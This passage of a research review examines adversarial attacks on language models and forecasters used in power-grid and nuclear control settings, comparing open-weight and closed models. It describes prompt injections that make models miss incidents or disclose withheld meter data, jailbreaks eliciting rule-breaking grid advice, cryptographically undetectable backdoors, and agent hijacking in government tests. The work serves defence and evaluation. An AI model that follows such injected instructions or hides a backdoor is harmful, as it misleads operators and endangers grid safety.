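An attacker now changes every reading by 0.1, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each change raises the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Together they raise it by

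1,000 × 0.001 = 1.0

and the score goes from −0.5 to +0.5. The program no longer reports the fault, although no single reading has moved by more than 0.1.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule behind this example. The score moves by the size of the change to each input, multiplied by the average size of the weights and the number of inputs, so with enough inputs, even tiny changes have a large effect. In one test, a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of unaltered images and 99% of images altered this way.

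Random errors of the same size do much less harm because they mostly cancel out. If each of the 1,000 readings were off by 0.1 in a random direction, the score would typically move by about 0.1 × 0.01 × √1,000, or 0.03. A utility could therefore test the program on noisy data for years without seeing the failure.

The attacker's advantage therefore comes from knowing which way to push each reading. Someone who has the weights can see this directly from them. Someone who can only query the program could change one reading at a time and watch the score, which would take about 1,000 queries. If the program returned only "fault" or "no fault", the attacker would learn nothing from most of those queries, because a single small change rarely alters the result.

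In a deep network, the weights don't give the direction as simply, but anyone who has them can find it by calculating the gradient, which lists how fast the score would change with each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an ordinary image and its altered version usually lie in regions where the network follows different linear rules, and that the network behaves less linearly in the attacker's direction than in a random one. This contradicts Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier view that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. The worked example shows how small changes can accumulate, but it doesn't fully explain why large networks fail.

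Falsifying grid measurements is harder because they have to agree with each other. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*, point out that false data must obey the laws of physics and get past the bad-data detectors that utilities already run. An attacker who shifts 1,000 readings independently will probably produce voltages and power flows that could not occur together. Free text has no such built-in check, so a note saying that a crew has finished its work can be false without violating any physical law.

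### Why text is harder to search, and how the weights help

An attacker can raise a voltage reading by 0.1, but can change text only by replacing whole tokens. A single replacement may change the output a lot or not at all. The attacker also can't try every possible passage, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁰² different passages of 20 tokens.

Gradients reduce the computation this search needs. Embeddings are numbers, so someone with the weights can calculate which small changes to them would push the output towards the attacker's goal, then look for real tokens that lie roughly in that direction. The gradient is accurate only for small changes, and swapping a token is a large one, so the attacker still has to run the model on each promising candidate. Nasr and colleagues report that one well-known method from 2023 took 500 rounds of 512 trials, or 256,000 runs of the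 model, to produce one 20-token passage. They call gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work directly on text.

Gradients may therefore matter less than work on images would suggest. According to *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), an attacker with the weights can also alter the parameters and manipulate the model's internal values while it runs. Both can help the attacker understand the model, but they affect only the attacker's own copy. The utility's copy still receives only text, unless the attacker can also tamper with the file before the utility installs it.

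The most obvious advantage of having a model's weights is that an attacker can test inputs as often as the hardware allows without anyone else seeing the failures. Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2023) warned in *Balancing Transparency and Risk*, an early review of open models, that attackers could prepare inputs on a local copy and then use them on the real target. They added that the same attacks are possible to some extent without the weights, but harder.

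An input that works reliably on an attacker's copy of the model may fail against the utility's real tool. The output depends on the whole input sequence as well as the weights, and the utility's prompt, retrieved documents and any further training may all be private. An attacker can reduce this uncertainty by looking for inputs that work under many plausible prompts, but such inputs are harder to find.

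### Repeated queries against a closed model

Without the weights, an attacker can still send an input, look at the result and adjust. How much the attacker learns from each attempt depends on the service. Nasr and colleagues distinguish services that return a score for each possible token from those that return only the finished text. Scores are more useful because the attacker can see from them that a failed attempt came close. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of attacks that slow models down, describes some that use only the response time as feedback. Such attacks threaten availability rather than integrity.

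Research has moved towards attacks that don't require access to the weights. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 papers on injection attacks published up to October 2025, of which only nine assumed access to the model's internals. The count reflects what researchers choose to study and doesn't compare success rates, but it makes it hard to argue that hiding the weights is a strong defence on its own.

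Nasr and colleagues provide the best evidence on how often such attacks succeed. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Two of the defences emphasise the trusted instructions in the prompt. A fixed set of attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that used only text succeeded more than 95% of the time. Google's Model Armor, a closed filter tested with the closed model Gemini 2.5 Pro, also failed more than 90% of the time. The most resistant filter failed 71% of the time.

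More than 500 human attackers in an online competition collectively succeeded on every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded on 69%.

The tests behind these figures favoured the attacker. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no limit on computing power, and they gave their search the filters' confidence scores, which a real service may not reveal. They warn against comparing the defences, because the tests differed. The models date from 2025 and newer ones have replaced them. The results show that a low attack success rate on a fixed test is weak evidence of how a defence will hold up against a determined attacker, but a utility can't use them to predict the success rate of attacks on a current model.

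In one of the experiments, keeping a defence secret also reduced the success rate, but most attacks still succeeded. The search defeated a system called MELON 76% of the time without information about how it worked, and 95% of the time with full information.

An outsider usually can't test crafted inputs on the utility's own tool, and may never see its output. But if the tool uses a closed model offered to the public, the attacker can open an account, write an imitation of the utility's prompt and test inputs on that. An attacker could run the same tests on a local copy of an open-weight model, but the provider of a closed model can watch them.

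### Transfer from one model to another

The second route against a closed model is transfer, in which an attacker prepares an input on an open-weight model and uses it on the closed one. Researchers noticed more than a decade ago that image classifiers with different designs and training data often fail on the same altered images. In one test by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network misclassified 40.9% of the images crafted against another network. The usual explanation is that models trained on similar tasks learn similar functions, and so share some weaknesses.

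Ye and colleagues recently tested an attack on two open-weight and four closed language models. They wrote text in the style of a model's own reasoning and placed it where outside text would appear, without using any weights or refining the text after a failure. In a test with harmful requests, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on both open-weight models and on one closed model, o4-mini, but only 17% to 52% of the time on the three closed GPT-5 models. In a second test, an agent summarised a web page that contained a hidden command to leak a file. The success rate in this test was between 56% and 70% for every model, and the closed models had no clear advantage.

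This is strong evidence of a shared weakness but weaker evidence of transfer in the strict sense, because Ye and colleagues imitated each target's own style instead of perfecting an input on one model and moving it to another. All six models also came from OpenAI, so their training may have had a lot in common. Transfer may be harder between models from unrelated developers. A closed model could be more exposed if its developer also publishes similar open-weight models.

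### What monitoring and rate limits change

A provider can log requests, limit how many each account may send, and suspend accounts that appear to be probing the model. These measures mainly make long searches harder. At a limit of 1,000 requests a day, a search of 256,000 runs, the number mentioned above, would take one account 256 days. An attacker could open more accounts, but that costs money and gives the provider more chances to notice a pattern.

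Rate limits do little against an attack that works within the first few attempts. An attacker whose input transfers from an open-weight model needs only a few requests to confirm that it works, and Ye and colleagues' method required no refinement. Rate limits also do little against a patient human expert who needs dozens of attempts instead of thousands.

David C expects most attackers to need to refine their attacks, and advises organisations to log inputs, outputs and tool calls so that failed attempts give an early warning. A utility can do this with either kind of model, but with an open-weight model most of the failures happen on the attacker's own computers, so the utility's log may contain only the finished attack. With a closed model, the early failures may appear in the provider's logs. The utility benefits only if the provider recognises them and acts, which the utility usually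 cannot check. Those logs may also hold the utility's own prompts, so better monitoring can mean the provider keeps more confidential grid data.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

The attacks described so far work on honestly trained models. A dishonest trainer may also hide a backdoor in the weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some settings nobody could find such a backdoor, given certain assumptions from cryptography.

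Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a program that approves or rejects loans. A dishonest company returns a program with normal accuracy and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the decision on any application by changing the application slightly. Formally, a backdoor consists of one procedure that trains the classifier and produces the key, and another that uses the key to turn an input x into a nearby input x′ that gets the opposite answer.

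The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the dishonest classifier from an honest one. For any such test A,

| Pr[A(honest) = 1] − Pr[A(backdoored) = 1] | is negligible

which means that the difference shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. What the test may examine makes a great difference, and there is a separate theorem for each case.

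If one-way functions exist, then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that an examiner who can only send queries can't detect. A one-way function is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse, and most of modern cryptography assumes that such functions exist. The backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A dishonest trainer adds a small signature checker to the normal network. On ordinary inputs, the check fails and the network answers as usual. When part of the input is a valid signature, the checker sets the answer instead.

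Ordinary testing won't trigger the backdoor, because that would require forging a signature by chance. In a simplified version with an n-bit check, a given input passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or about 1 in 10³⁰ for 100 bits. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. Reading the weights would not reveal a working trigger, but it might reveal the signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide. They acknowledge that someone who has the model may be able to tell that it has a backdoor.

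The second theorem is stronger because it holds even when the examiner can read all the network's weights and the training data, but it covers far fewer models. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that produces a network with a single hidden layer. The method draws that layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer. The dishonest trainer follows the method exactly, except for drawing the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Detecting the pattern would be as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe even quantum computers can't solve efficiently. Publishing the training data and code would not expose the fraud, because the trainer tampers only with the random numbers.

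An attacker triggers this backdoor by adding the same secret pattern to any input, so anyone who sees one triggered input beside the original can copy the pattern. The signature version doesn't have this weakness. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another type of network with one hidden layer, using a different assumption.

A language model has many layers, and its developer adjusts the weights in all of them through long training. Goldwasser and colleagues call the second construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that kind of training. However, they show that most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive further training of the network by the standard method, so a utility could not rely on its own fine-tuning to remove one.

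Both theorems describe what a dishonest trainer could do, and neither is evidence that any real model contains a backdoor. They concern classifiers that take a list of numbers and give one of two answers, while a language model takes text and generates more text. A careless attacker may also leave obvious traces, so the theorems don't imply that every backdoor is undetectable. They do show that a clean result from any number of queries can't prove a model safe. This is a problem for customers of closed models, who can only query them. Someone with the weights can examine more than the model's answers, but the second theorem suggests that this may not always be enough.

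A recent result is more encouraging for open-weight models. Many practical backdoors come from data poisoning, in which the attacker adds training examples that pair a trigger with a bad answer. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who relies only on the labels of such examples can't hide the trigger rule the way a signature does. If a model could learn the rule from those examples, a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples could repeat the training and learn it too. In experiments on four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from the defender.

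The condition about examples is hard to meet, because a utility that has just downloaded a model has no examples of the trigger and may get them only after an incident. Kaneko's proof covers reconstructing a trigger rule from examples, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also does not apply to Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions, which insert the backdoor through the random numbers or the weights rather than the labels.

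## Experiments on grid tasks: false reports and leaked data

Researchers listed the dangers of language models in power systems before anyone tried an attack on a grid task. In the four-page article *Applying large language models to power systems*, Ruan, Liang and colleagues (2024) named four threats and called for real-world testing. Others have since run experiments in which altered text made models overlook incidents, reveal meter data or advise breaking reliability rules. Altered numbers also made forecasts of electricity use less accurate. Most of these experiments used models that are now out of date, and few compared open-weight and closed models under the same conditions.

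### Four threats without tests

One threat is the theft of operating data. A utility may make one assistant available to many departments, and an intruder who reaches it can ask about control strategies or the state of the network. Ruan and colleagues link this threat to false data injection, in which an attacker feeds falsified measurements to the grid's software. That attack requires some knowledge of the grid's current state, which outsiders have found hard to get but could get much more easily through an assistant.

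Ruan and colleagues also warn that someone could tamper with the training data, or with the parameters of a model the utility has already installed, causing wrong decisions over a long period. They use the term semantic divergence for changes to a question or an answer on its way between the operator and the model. For example, an operator who asks for the present load (the total demand for electricity) might get a past one. An attacker could also make the model unavailable by flooding it with requests, or by sending a few that take very long to process, perhaps to distract from another attack.

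The article doesn't estimate how likely the threats are and treats all language models alike, but some of the threats depend on where the model runs. An attacker would have to break into the provider's systems to alter a hosted model's parameters, whereas a local model's parameters are in a file on the utility's own server. A flood of requests to a shared service could stop a utility's tool even if the attacker was not targeting that utility.

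### Messages that hide an incident

Li, Yang and Sun ran the first tests on grid data. They considered two kinds of attacker, neither of which needs the model's weights. The first is an outsider who can alter a message before it reaches the utility's model but never sees the answer. The second can question a utility's assistant and wants information that the utility has told the assistant to withhold.

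Li and colleagues left out jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its developer's safety rules, usually to obtain harmful content. The omission makes sense for a tool that sorts messages, because an attacker who wants a utility to misfile an incident report has no use for such content. It matters more for an assistant that advises operators, and other researchers have since tested jailbreaks on that kind of assistant.

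For the first attacker, Li and colleagues asked five models whether each of 423 news messages reported an incident at a renewable energy facility. The open-weight models were Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-V3, and the closed ones were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0. On unaltered messages, the models answered correctly 88.9% to 93.8% of the time, so even the best made about 26 mistakes.

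Li and colleagues then added text to the messages to make the models answer "no". Recall, the share of real incidents identified, fell to zero for all five models. Their accuracy fell to 52.2%, the same score a program would get by answering "no" to every message, because about 221 of the 423 messages reported no incident.

The 52.2% figure also depends on the mix of messages. If only one message in a hundred concerned a real incident, a model that always answered "no" would be 99% accurate. A utility that monitored only accuracy might therefore see it rise from the usual 90% or so while the model missed every incident. To notice the attack, the utility would have to track recall, the share of real incidents the model catches, and someone would have to identify those incidents without relying on the model.

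One variation of the added text forced the answer "yes", and another reversed the model's normal answer. Both also worked, though less completely against Gemini 2.0. A model that answered "yes" to all 423 messages would be 47.8% accurate and raise 221 false alarms, which would waste staff time but soon attract attention. A complete reversal would cut accuracy from 93.8% to 6.2%, and staff would probably notice that too. Forcing "no" is more dangerous for a utility because staff get no alert that would prompt them to check.

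The outsider in this test alters someone else's message in transit. Encryption and digital signatures can prevent that, whichever model the utility uses. They don't help when the attacker is the sender, and anyone can write to a utility or post a report online.

### Meter data the assistant should have withheld

For the second attacker, Li and colleagues gave an assistant meter data and instructed it to withhold them. All five models refused when sent 100 plain requests but disclosed the data when sent 100 crafted ones.

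A utility that tested its assistant only with plain requests would have concluded, after 100 refusals, that the data were safe. All 100 crafted requests succeeded. If such requests failed 3% of the time, the chance of that result would be only about 5%, so their true success rate was probably above 97%. This estimate applies only to requests like the ones Li and colleagues wrote, and doesn't show how many other wordings would have worked.

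The weakness is partly in the design, because the assistant both holds the data and controls who can see them. Ruan and colleagues had suggested limiting the operational data a model can reach, and modifying sensitive data so that they remain useful for ordinary work but not for an attack. A utility could also have separate software check each user's permissions and pass the model only the records that user may see, so that a crafted request could not extract the rest. An instruction hidden in a document might still make an agent send an outsider the records that a legitimate user is allowed to see.

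### Whether open weights made a difference

Neither test shows a clear difference between open-weight and closed models, and neither could have shown much of one, because every model missed every incident and disclosed the data every time. Weaker attacks or added defences might have separated the models. Only the variations on the message test did, and the model that partly resisted was closed, but one model is too little evidence for a general rule.

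The five models also differed in more than their openness. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, more than 80 times as many as the Llama model. Li and colleagues used it through its developer's hosted service, so any filter the service applied would have affected the result. Neither attack used the weights, so the tests can't measure the advantage an attacker gains from having them.

Newer models have replaced all five, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the two tests on the models of 2026. Li and colleagues also added no defences, such as a filter for suspicious messages. A filter might work better against their outsider than it did in Nasr and colleagues' experiments, because someone who never sees the output can't learn from failed attempts. Sorting news is also a very different task from controlling a grid.

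### Authorised users who want bad advice

Hammadia, Rea and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Jailbreaking Vulnerabilities in LLMs Deployed as Assistants for Smart Grid Operations*, tested the jailbreaks that Li and colleagues left out. Their attacker is an authorised user, such as an operator, who wants the assistant to recommend something reliability standards forbid. They based their scenarios on nine NERC standards covering emergency operations, transmission operations and cybersecurity, and tried three attack methods on three closed models.

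The attacks succeeded 33.1% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between models. Claude 3.5 Haiku resisted every attempt, while the attacks succeeded 44.34% of the time on GPT-4o mini and 55.04% on Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. All three models are closed, so openness can't explain the differences. A utility would probably learn more from testing the models it is considering than from knowing whether they are open-weight or closed.

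The most effective method, DeepInception, sets the request inside a fictional scene and succeeded 63.17% of the time. It never worked on Haiku, so if each model faced the same number of attempts, its combined success rate on GPT-4o mini and Gemini must have been about 95%. On similar assumptions, the other two methods averaged about 18%. Hammadia and colleagues then refined the wording of those two, and the success rate in the follow-up test was 30.6%. The first figure was therefore low partly because they had worded the original attacks less well.

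Haiku's score of zero would be more useful alongside a measure of how often it answers legitimate questions correctly. A model that refused every question about the standards would also score zero, but it would not help an operator who needed the correct procedure in an emergency.

How much danger this attacker adds is also debatable. An experienced operator can break a rule without asking a model how. But a less experienced employee could get a workable plan from the assistant, and anyone seeking approval for a reckless action could cite the assistant's recommendation.

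### Altered data and demand forecasts

Operators use load forecasts to decide in advance which power plants to start. Researchers had found ways to attack these forecasts before anyone used language models for them. *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019) describes an attack that altered the temperatures supplied to a neural network that forecast the Swiss load. Changes of at most 1°F moved the forecast by more than 500 megawatts at some times, about the output of a mid-sized gas-fired plant. Changes of up to 5°F caused errors of more than 1,200 megawatts, and the temperature curve still looked much like the original.

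Lowering a load forecast does more harm than raising it, according to *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019). A forecast that is too high leads operators to start more generators than they need, but one that is too low may leave them without enough running to meet the real load.

Some newer forecasters use language models or models built like them. LLMTime writes past values as text and has an ordinary language model continue the series. Time-LLM converts the series into a form that an existing language model can process. TimeGPT, a closed product from the company Nixtla, is built like a language model but trained on series of numbers instead of text.

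Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, attacked all three. They altered the past values by about 2% of each data set's average to try to make the forecast resemble random noise. Without using the weights, they estimated which changes would do the most harm by comparing the forecasts from slightly different inputs. A rough estimate takes as few as two forecasts, so rate limits would hardly slow such an attacker.

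Two of the data sets in these tests contain hourly readings from electricity transformers. The table, calculated from Liu and colleagues' results, shows how much the attack increased the average forecast error on each. The last two rows are for smaller forecasters that do not use a language model.

| Forecaster | Type | Increase in error, first data set | Increase in error, second data set |
|---|---|---|---|
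| LLMTime with GPT-3.5 | Closed | 17% | 10% |
| LLMTime with GPT-4 | Closed | 15% | 22% |
| LLMTime with Llama 2 | Open-weight | 3% | 14% |
| LLMTime with Mistral | Open-weight | 8% | 13% |
| Time-LLM with GPT-2 | Open-weight | 23% | 22% |
| TimeGPT | Closed, trained on numbers | 3% | 5% |
| iTransformer | No language model | 4% | 4% |
| TimesNet | No language model | 5% | 2% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that forecasters based on language models are generally less robust than smaller forecasters. The transformer data mostly support this for the models trained on text, but TimeGPT did about as well as the smaller forecasters. TimeGPT did much worse on exchange rates, where the attack increased its error by half.

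The table shows no sign that open weights made a forecaster easier to attack from outside. Under the same LLMTime method, the errors of Llama 2 and Mistral rose less on average than those of the two GPT models, although they were mostly larger before the attack. Some of the differences may be due to chance. Random noise of the same size usually increased errors less than the attack did, but on the second data set it increased Llama 2's error slightly more.

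### How much the weights helped

In *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured more directly what an attacker gains from having the weights. They used TimesFM, an open-weight forecaster that Google trained on 100 billion data points, to forecast electricity consumption in northern Illinois. Their main measure was R², the share of the variation in the real values that the forecast accounts for. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one that always predicts the average scores zero.

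Without an attack, TimesFM scored 77.4%. Liu and colleagues' query-only method reduced this to 59.0%. Ma and colleagues then used the weights to calculate gradients, with the same limit on the size of the changes. A single-step attack reduced the score to 43.5%, and the strongest iterative attack reduced it to 16.1%, leaving the forecast of little use.

This is good evidence that the weights can help, but part of the difference may come from the choice of target, because the gradient attacks pushed the forecast towards zero, whereas Liu and colleagues designed theirs to push it towards noise. For an older type of forecaster, however, *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* found that an attack that estimated the gradients from queries caused about as much error as one that used the weights.

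Keeping the weights private did not protect TimeGPT from the query attack. Its score on the Illinois data fell from 78.4% to 61.4%, a drop similar to TimesFM's. On Romanian consumption data, TimeGPT fell from 93.6% to 63.4% and TimesFM from 88.3% to 70.5%, so the closed model lost more. Ma and colleagues paid only $99 a month for access to TimeGPT, on a plan that allowed 10,000 requests. However, they made sure the attacks succeeded before testing a defence, so the drops in score may overstate how well such attacks usually work.

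An attacker could rehearse on real data with a downloaded copy of TimesFM, because the Illinois figures come from a public archive kept by PJM, the region's grid operator. The attacker also has to get false values into the live data that the utility's own forecaster receives, which is harder. Ma and colleagues consider this step realistic because forecasts often draw on smart meters, solar inverters and outside data suppliers, which the utility may trust only partly.

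Their defence makes several shorter series out of each input, for example by taking every third value, and compares the resulting forecasts. Forecasts from unaltered data tend to agree, but those from altered data tend to disagree, because an attacker fits the changes to the full series and their effects on the shorter ones are less predictable. The method needs only inputs and outputs, so a customer of a closed forecaster can use it too.

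With TimesFM and the Illinois data, this check missed no more than 1% of the altered series, even when the attacker had used the weights. It raised a false alarm on 3.9% of the unaltered series, so a utility that forecasts every hour would get about one false alarm a day. The worst result in the main tests was for Time-LLM on transformer data, where the check missed 8.7% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 7.2% of the unaltered series. Each of these percentages is based on only 69 series.

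Ma and colleagues also tried an attack that altered only 40% of the values, and the check missed 1% of these series. A harder test would use an attacker who knows about the check and fits the changes to the shorter series as well. Nasr and colleagues' results with text filters are a reason to wait for such a test before relying on the method.

### False news and current models

A filter that looks for commands won't catch a fabricated report that only describes something that never happened. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) tested such reports on systems that search for news and then forecast stock prices or the outcomes of prediction markets. The attacker knows only the question and publishes a false article, with no access to the model or its search software. After reading the article, every frontier model tested (the most capable of their time) reversed between 74% and 82% of its forecasts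 that had disagreed with the article.

The attack also requires the model's search to find the false article. In tests that copied the designs of two leading forecasting systems, which search for every related article, the search found it in about 90% of runs. If the chance of finding the article is independent of its chance of changing the forecast, the attack would reverse roughly 67% to 74% of opposing forecasts. More thorough searching normally makes a forecast better informed, but here it also increased exposure to the false article.

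Two published defences each stopped a single article but failed after a small change to the attack. Together they held against four articles but failed against sixteen. They also changed 29% of decisions when there was no attack, and discarded 39% of the genuine news. A utility that used them to protect an incident-monitoring tool might lose real reports.

These percentages don't carry over directly to grid work. A grid operator can often compare a report with its own measurements, because a plant that has shut down stops delivering power. But measurements can't yet confirm or refute a report that a large factory will close tomorrow, and a demand forecast may depend on that kind of news.

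Few experiments have tested current models on decisions about the grid. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) tested three current Claude models on a simulated feeder (a local distribution line), and an injected note led two of them to give a few unsafe approvals. Researchers have also simulated other critical plants, such as the nuclear control room in *NRT-Bench* (2026).

More tests on power systems may follow. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes Stormbreaker, which the department developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to test language models and agents in power systems and operational technology. Conditions in the testbed can change during a test. Li and colleagues used a fixed set of 423 messages, so an answer had no effect on the messages that followed. In a control room, a wrong answer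 can change what the operator does next, and therefore what the model has to deal with afterwards.

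## Comparative tests: open-weight and closed models under the same attacks

To compare open-weight and closed models fairly, researchers have to give both the same attacks, use attacks that sometimes fail, and run enough of them to rule out chance. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 come close to meeting these conditions. The one most like a grid control room found almost no difference between the two. In broader tests of AI agents, closed models from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, mostly did better, but they differ from their open-weight rivals in much more than whether their weights are public.

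### A simulated nuclear control room

In *NRT-Bench*, published in June 2026, five agents run a simulated nuclear power plant. A senior reactor operator has the final say. A reactor operator runs the reactor side, a turbine operator runs the steam and generating side, and an auxiliary operator does minor jobs in the field. A safety adviser reviews the others' decisions. One model plays all five roles in each run, so the results are for whole teams made up of a single model.

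The attacker sends the team up to ten messages, posing for example as a regulator, a manager or a supplier. The attack succeeds if the plant loses one of six critical safety functions, such as control of the nuclear reaction or removal of heat from the core. The simulator determines this from the plant's pressures, temperatures and alarms, and ends the run as soon as a function is lost. This measure of harm doesn't depend on how anyone reads the text, whereas many other tests ask a language model to judge whether an answer was harmful, and the judge can be wrong. The measure is also strict, because an attack that only weakens a safety function doesn't count as a success.

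For the main comparison, the researchers replayed 149 recorded attack sessions against four models, sending each model the same messages in the same order. They accessed the two closed models through the providers' services and ran the two open-weight models themselves. The table converts the published rates into numbers of sessions and adds 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly the range of true rates consistent with each count.

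| Model | Weights | Sessions lost, out of 149 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 13 | 8.7% | 5.2% to 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Closed | 17 | 11.4% | 7.2% to 17.5% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Open-weight | 17 | 11.4% | 7.2% to 17.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Open-weight | 18 | 12.1% | 7.8% to 18.3% |

The closed models lost 30 of 298 sessions (10.1%), and the open-weight models lost 35 of 298 (11.7%). If the sessions were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 3 percentage points in favour of the open-weight models to about 7 in favour of the closed ones. Reliably detecting a true difference of 1.7 points would have required more than 5,000 sessions for each kind of model. The replay therefore makes a very large gap unlikely for these models and attacks, but it doesn't prove that the two kinds are equally safe.

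Fifty of the 149 sessions defeated at least one model, and none defeated all four. The published counts imply that 37 sessions defeated exactly one model, 11 defeated two and 2 defeated three. *NRT-Bench* concludes that the models have largely separate weaknesses. That may be true, but chance would produce a similar pattern. If each model failed at random at its own rate, about 55 sessions would defeat at least one model, and a session that defeated all four would be very unlikely. Each model faced each session only once, so the results don't show how many of these failures would happen again.

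Neither type of model did consistently better across the different kinds of attack, either. When attackers claimed false authority, the closed models lost 12 of 62 sessions and the open-weight models lost 6. When attackers invented an emergency to rush the team, the closed models lost 6 of 96 and the open-weight models lost 16. These numbers are small, but a utility that expects impostors more than false emergencies might reasonably choose a model other than the one that lost the fewest sessions overall.

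*NRT-Bench* also suggests combining models. If the plant had carried out an action only when all four models allowed it, none of the 149 sessions would have succeeded. This is an untested best case. Four models take longer and cost more than one, they will sometimes disagree about a legitimate action, and an attacker who knew about the arrangement could look for messages that mislead all of them.

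### Fresh attacks reversed the order

In a separate run, an attacking model wrote new messages for each of the two closed models, adjusting each message based on the effect of the previous one. Over 574 valid sessions per model, the attacks succeeded in 23.7% of sessions against GPT-5.4 mini and 37.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 had done best in the replay but did worse than GPT-5.4 mini in this run.

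The fresh run is better evidence of a difference between GPT and Claude. In the replay they were only four sessions apart, which could easily be luck, whereas their 95% intervals in the fresh run (20.4% to 27.3% for GPT, 33.7% to 41.4% for Claude) don't overlap. The replay also left out one of the eight combinations of plant condition and safeguards, the one in which GPT had done best, but this doesn't explain the reversal. Without that combination, GPT would still have lost about 27% of the fresh sessions and Claude about 37%.

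A more likely explanation is that a recorded message can't be adapted to the model's answers. An attacker who sees one approach fail can try another, and Claude seems to have been more exposed to that. The replay may also have accidentally favoured some models, because the researchers developed part of its material against one particular model. They didn't run fresh attacks against Qwen or Gemma. The gap between the open-weight models' 11% to 12% and the closed models' 24% to 38% therefore doesn't show that open weights are safer.

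The value of added safeguards also depended on the model. The researchers ran half of the fresh sessions with all the optional safeguards, including a rule that two agents must agree on major actions. GPT's losses fell from 27.1% to 20.2% with the safeguards, while Claude's rose from 36.4% to 38.5%. With fewer than 300 sessions in each group, chance could easily explain Claude's rise and might just explain GPT's fall.

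The safety adviser produced a clearer difference. With the plant running normally and the other safeguards on, adding the adviser reduced GPT's losses from 15 sessions in 72 to one. Claude's losses rose from 24 to 31, but that increase could be chance, so the safest conclusion is that the adviser helped GPT and didn't help Claude. The adviser ran on the same language model as the rest of the team. A utility that tests its safeguards with one model and later switches to another would therefore have to test them again.

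These tests all used a simplified, text-based simulator with one random seed per model. The results are informative about teams of agents under pressure, but much less so about reactors or power grids.

### Government tests of agent hijacking

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models for agent hijacking, which is prompt injection through material an agent reads while working, such as an email. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, covers three open-weight models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It reports that agents based on the most secure of the three, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

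*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that an earlier DeepSeek model, R1, tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. The difference is large in both absolute and relative terms.

CAISI's evaluation included one American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, alongside the closed models GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4. Comparing gpt-oss with the closed models could in principle separate the effect of open weights from the effect of the developer. If gpt-oss resisted hijacking as well as GPT-5 did, DeepSeek's poor results would have to come from something other than its published weights, most likely its training. But NIST's announcement gives only a single hijacking average for "U.S. frontier models". It doesn't report gpt-oss separately or state whether the average includes it. The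 evaluation was meant to compare American models with Chinese ones, and it supports a conclusion about DeepSeek much better than one about open weights.

CAISI's next two evaluations did not test hijacking. In November 2025 it assessed the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, again including gpt-oss, and measured capabilities and censorship. In April 2026 it assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro only on capability and cost.

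In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) again included hijacking tests. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June. The test agent works in a simulated office with emails, a calendar and documents, where CAISI plants its attacks. For each model, CAISI used one set of scenarios to find the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, then measured how well that attack worked on another set. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

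CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this search than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. This part of the test covered only one malicious task and one delivery method, with five runs per model, and CAISI describes the result cautiously.

GLM-5.2's record against the public attacks shows that a model with published weights can resist well-known injections. The closed models still did better against the tailored injections. However, every open-weight model CAISI lists in its security tests is Chinese and every closed one is American, so the tests can't separate the effects of openness, country and developer.

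### 272,000 attempts by human attackers

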